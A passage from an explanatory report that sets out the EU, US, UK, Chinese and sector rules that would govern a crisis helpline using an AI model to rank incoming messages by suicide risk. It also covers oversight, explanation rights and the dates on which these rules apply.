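Under the ruling, the charity must still tell help-seekers about the vendor, even if the vendor could never identify them, because the Court judged the duty to disclose recipients from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. A privacy notice may list categories of recipient, such as "software providers", instead of naming companies. But if Callum asks who received his messages, he is normally entitled to the companies' names under an earlier CJEU ruling from 2023.

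### Whether the AI Act covers the queue

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes point 5(d) of that annex, which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters and medical aid, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

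The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the best guide to the meaning of point 5(d). The Commission took comments until 23 July, and the guidelines were still a draft in September. Several of the examples for point 5(d) closely resemble helpline work, though none mentions charity helplines.

| Example in the Commission's draft | High-risk? | Closest use at a helpline |
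|---|---|---|
| Software that identifies life-threatening calls in an emergency queue and alerts a call-taker | Yes | Ordering the queue |
| Software that listens during an emergency call for signs of danger | Yes | Flagging risk during a conversation |
| A chatbot that judges how urgently people need emergency mental health services | Yes | An automated welcome service |
| Software that only transcribes emergency calls | No | Transcribing calls |
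| Simulated scenarios for training emergency staff | No | Practice conversations for volunteers |

The charity's strongest argument is that it does not receive emergency calls. The Commission interprets that term partly through telecoms law, where emergency communications go to answering points run by public authorities or by private organisations that the state recognises. Text messages can count as emergency communications, but a charity with its own number usually isn't such an answering point.

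The triage wording is harder to avoid. The draft does not define emergency healthcare. The Commission classifies the mental health chatbot as high-risk because it directs responses, may misclassify people and performs "a first emergency triage function". A model that ranks Callum's message does a similar job. The charity could still argue that it offers emotional support, not emergency healthcare. A small listening service could argue this more convincingly than a helpline that works with the state's crisis teams and can send ambulances.

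Point 5(d) is also badly worded. Read literally, it covers AI used to "dispatch" triage systems, which makes little sense. The draft repeats this wording in its list of covered uses, but its examples treat triage systems themselves as high-risk. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the charity would be wise to plan as if its queue model were high-risk.

A counsellor making the final choice would not change the classification. The European Commission states that the law requires human involvement in high-risk systems, and that this involvement does not exempt them from the category. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health or behaviour. Estimating someone's suicide risk appears to fit that definition, so the exemption probably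 doesn't apply.

The same result could follow in two other ways. If the vendor sells its model as a tool for predicting suicide or guiding treatment, the software may be a medical device and subject to medical device rules. A system that infers emotions from callers' voices could fall under a separate Annex III entry on emotion recognition. That entry covers only systems that use biometric data, so it should not apply to a model that reads only text.

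### What high-risk status would require

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A ranked list would probably not meet this requirement if staff could not see who was at the bottom or switch back to order of arrival.

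Under Article 26, the charity must choose overseers who have the necessary training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If the charity provides a public service, Article 27 may require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the model.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person took part, so Callum could ask for an explanation even if a counsellor had chosen from the ranked list. The duty to tell people about the software matters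 because someone who gave up after 20 minutes, without learning that it had ranked him, would be unlikely to ask for an explanation.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The regulation is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

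| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's general rules, including disclosure when people interact directly with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities using older high-risk systems |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the first three dates. By then, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had come out, the one on quality management. Vendors that follow such standards can presume that they comply with the matching requirements, but for now they have few standards to follow.

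The last date comes from McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), which also describes an exception. A system in use before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. The charity could therefore install a queue model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting those rules. This would be difficult with a language model that the vendor updates every few months, because replacing the model could change the rating of every message and so would be hard to dismiss as a minor change.

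It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Callum would probably struggle to enforce the right before then.

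The charity must already take measures to support AI literacy among its staff and others who operate the system for it, which would include volunteers. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. It also extended a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. A helpline may now be able to use data on ethnicity to check whether its model ranks members of an ethnic minority too low, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

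Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless it is obvious. This covers an automated welcome service. It probably doesn't cover a copilot's draft that a counsellor reads and sends, because the help-seeker is interacting with the counsellor. The GDPR may still require the charity to disclose that another company receives the messages, but the AI Act largely leaves open whether people must be told about drafts.

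### United States

No general federal law gives help-seekers in the United States a right to human review of their place in a queue. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that send insurance claims or certain other transactions electronically. It usually doesn't cover a charity that answers texts for free and never bills insurers, even if some of the charity's counsellors are licensed therapists. A helpline run by a hospital or clinic that bills insurers may be covered.

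The 988 network can include both centres that HIPAA covers and centres it does not, so two people who text the same number could have different legal protection. Where HIPAA applies, the vendor must sign an agreement limiting how it uses the data. HIPAA lets a centre disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and places few restrictions on properly de-identified records. It does not require the centre to explain a risk rating.

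The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that make misleading privacy promises. In 2023, it ordered BetterHelp, an online counselling company, to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health information private but shared data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires explicit consent before most other disclosures.

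In 2024, the FTC settled with Cerebral, whose message detector was described earlier. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had passed the data of nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok through tracking tools on its websites and apps. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and stop using health information for most advertising. The company could have a good crisis detector and still mishandle its patients' data, so a helpline needs to check a vendor's privacy practices separately from its accuracy.

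The FTC's general powers mostly don't cover genuine charities, but they do cover for-profit vendors, which are often more likely than the charities to reuse data commercially. The FTC's orders against BetterHelp and Cerebral bind only those two companies, but others can infer from them what the FTC considers unlawful.

State law can fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most organisations in March 2024, has no general exemption for charities. An organisation may collect health data only with consent or to provide a service the person asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent unless it is necessary for that service, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. People can demand that their data be deleted, and the organisation must notify others that received it. The definition of health data includes inferences made by algorithms, so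 a risk rating should count.

The service Callum requested arguably includes ranking the queue, but it does not include training a vendor's product. The Act excludes data protected by HIPAA. It also excludes contractors that process data for a government agency, so some state-funded crisis centres may be exempt while an independent charity is not.

Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect "emotions or mental states". AI may suggest treatment only if a professional reviews and approves the suggestion. The law allows administrative uses of AI. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

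The ban on detecting mental states would be a serious problem for a suicide risk model if the law covered helplines. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials, but doesn't specifically exempt crisis helplines. Its definition of peer support requires lived experience of mental illness or recovery, which many volunteers don't have. However, the law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health. If ordinary crisis support counted as therapy, volunteers could not provide it even without AI, which legislators probably didn't intend. A helpline with licensed therapists on staff has more reason to ask the state regulator before using such a model.

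### Britain and China

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow such decisions if the people affected can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so it would still count if a counsellor just clicked "accept".

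The change benefits helplines less than most organisations, because stricter limits remain for decisions based on health data. A significant automated decision based on such data still needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest ground and a contractual or legal basis. If the charity's ranking has no meaningful human involvement, the charity will find these conditions nearly as hard to meet as the EU's.

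British law is clearer about when a service may handle the messages at all. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition for confidential counselling, advice and support that lets a service use health data without consent if people cannot give it, if the service can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or if asking would harm the service. The use must also be necessary and in the substantial public interest. This condition suits a crisis conversation much better than asking people to agree to a long set of terms, but it would not justify using their messages to build an unrelated product.

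China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats medical and health information as sensitive. An organisation that processes it needs a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards, and must assess the impact beforehand. Any consent it relies on must be separate from general terms. The law allows processing without consent in an emergency to protect someone's life. That exception would cover sending help to Callum, but it is a doubtful basis for analysing every call.

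People can request an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. A helpline user who refused to be ranked automatically would presumably be answered in order of arrival, which could leave someone in danger waiting longer. China's Mental Health Law separately requires psychological counsellors to respect clients' privacy and keep what they learn confidential.

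These rules affect research that sends de-identified transcripts to outside companies, as Deng and colleagues did for PsyCrisisBench. The Chinese data law does not cover anonymised information, but information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. A transcript that still contains a distinctive life story may not meet that test. If the transcript is still personal information, anyone sending it abroad normally has further duties, including obtaining separate consent where consent is the legal basis.

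### Rules from the sector itself

Helpline organisations could answer questions that legislators have left open, such as how long someone ranked low in the queue may wait. So far they have published little that a charity could apply directly to its queue.

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has a taskforce on AI. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes plans for policy briefs, position statements and guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies. The taskforce also aims to involve people with lived experience and people in poorer countries, where regulation is often weaker. IASP can influence its members and funders, but it cannot punish a helpline that ignores its advice.

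Vibrant Emotional Health administers the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States. The Lifeline's *About* page describes a network that combines local care with "national standards and best practices". Network standards could be more effective than general guidance because a centre must work with Vibrant to receive 988 contacts. Before buying a model to rank its queue, a centre should ask Vibrant whether it needs approval, who may receive the messages, and whether staff must be able to switch the ranking off.

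Individual helplines have made narrower commitments. Crisis Text Line and Shout have privacy notices, and Whakarongorau Aotearoa has promised to be open about its automated welcome service. A privacy notice is easier to enforce than a set of principles, because regulators can compare what the organisation promised with what it did. But neither notice gives a maximum wait for people whom the model ranks low, or an error rate at which the helpline would stop using the model. Either charity could publish both figures without waiting for a regulator.

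The table sets out the main requirements for the charity's queue as of December 2026.

| Requirement | Source | Whom it binds | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground for using health data | GDPR, Articles 6 and 9 | Helplines in the EU | Which exception covers volunteers ranking messages without consent |
| Assess the impact first | GDPR, Article 35 | Helplines in the EU whose data use is likely to be high-risk | How to consult people who have been in crisis |
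| Limit solely automated decisions | GDPR, Article 22; SCHUFA ruling | Helplines, and possibly vendors that supply scores | Whether a place in a queue is significant enough, and how much reliance is too much |
| Explain the procedure actually applied | GDPR, Article 15; C-203/22 | Controllers making automated decisions | What counts as an adequate explanation of a language model |
| Tell people who receives their data | GDPR, Article 13; *EDPS v SRB* | The helpline that collects the messages | When coded free text stops being personal data for the vendor |
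| Provide human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Vendors and helplines, if the system is high-risk | Whether a charity's queue is emergency healthcare triage |
| Explain the AI's role in a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Helplines using high-risk systems | Whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027 |
| Protect health records and limit vendors' use | HIPAA | US centres that are covered providers, and their vendors | The status of each centre in a mixed network |
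| Keep privacy promises | FTC law; BetterHelp and Cerebral orders | Mainly companies; each order binds only the company it names | How far the FTC can act when a charity and a company share data |
| Get consent for uses beyond the service | Washington's My Health My Data Act | Most organisations serving people in Washington | Which state-funded centres are exempt |
| Keep AI from detecting mental states in therapy | Illinois's 2025 law | Licensed professionals | Whether crisis support counts as therapy |
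| Allow people to contest automated decisions | UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Helplines in Britain | How much human involvement is "meaningful" in a fast-moving queue |
| Explain automated decisions and allow refusal | China's Personal Information Protection Law | Helplines in China | How refusal would work in a ranked queue |
| Follow network standards | Vibrant Emotional Health | Centres in the 988 network | What the standards require of AI |
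| Follow professional guidance | IASP | Nobody, unless a funder or helpline adopts it | What the planned guidance will recommend for queues |
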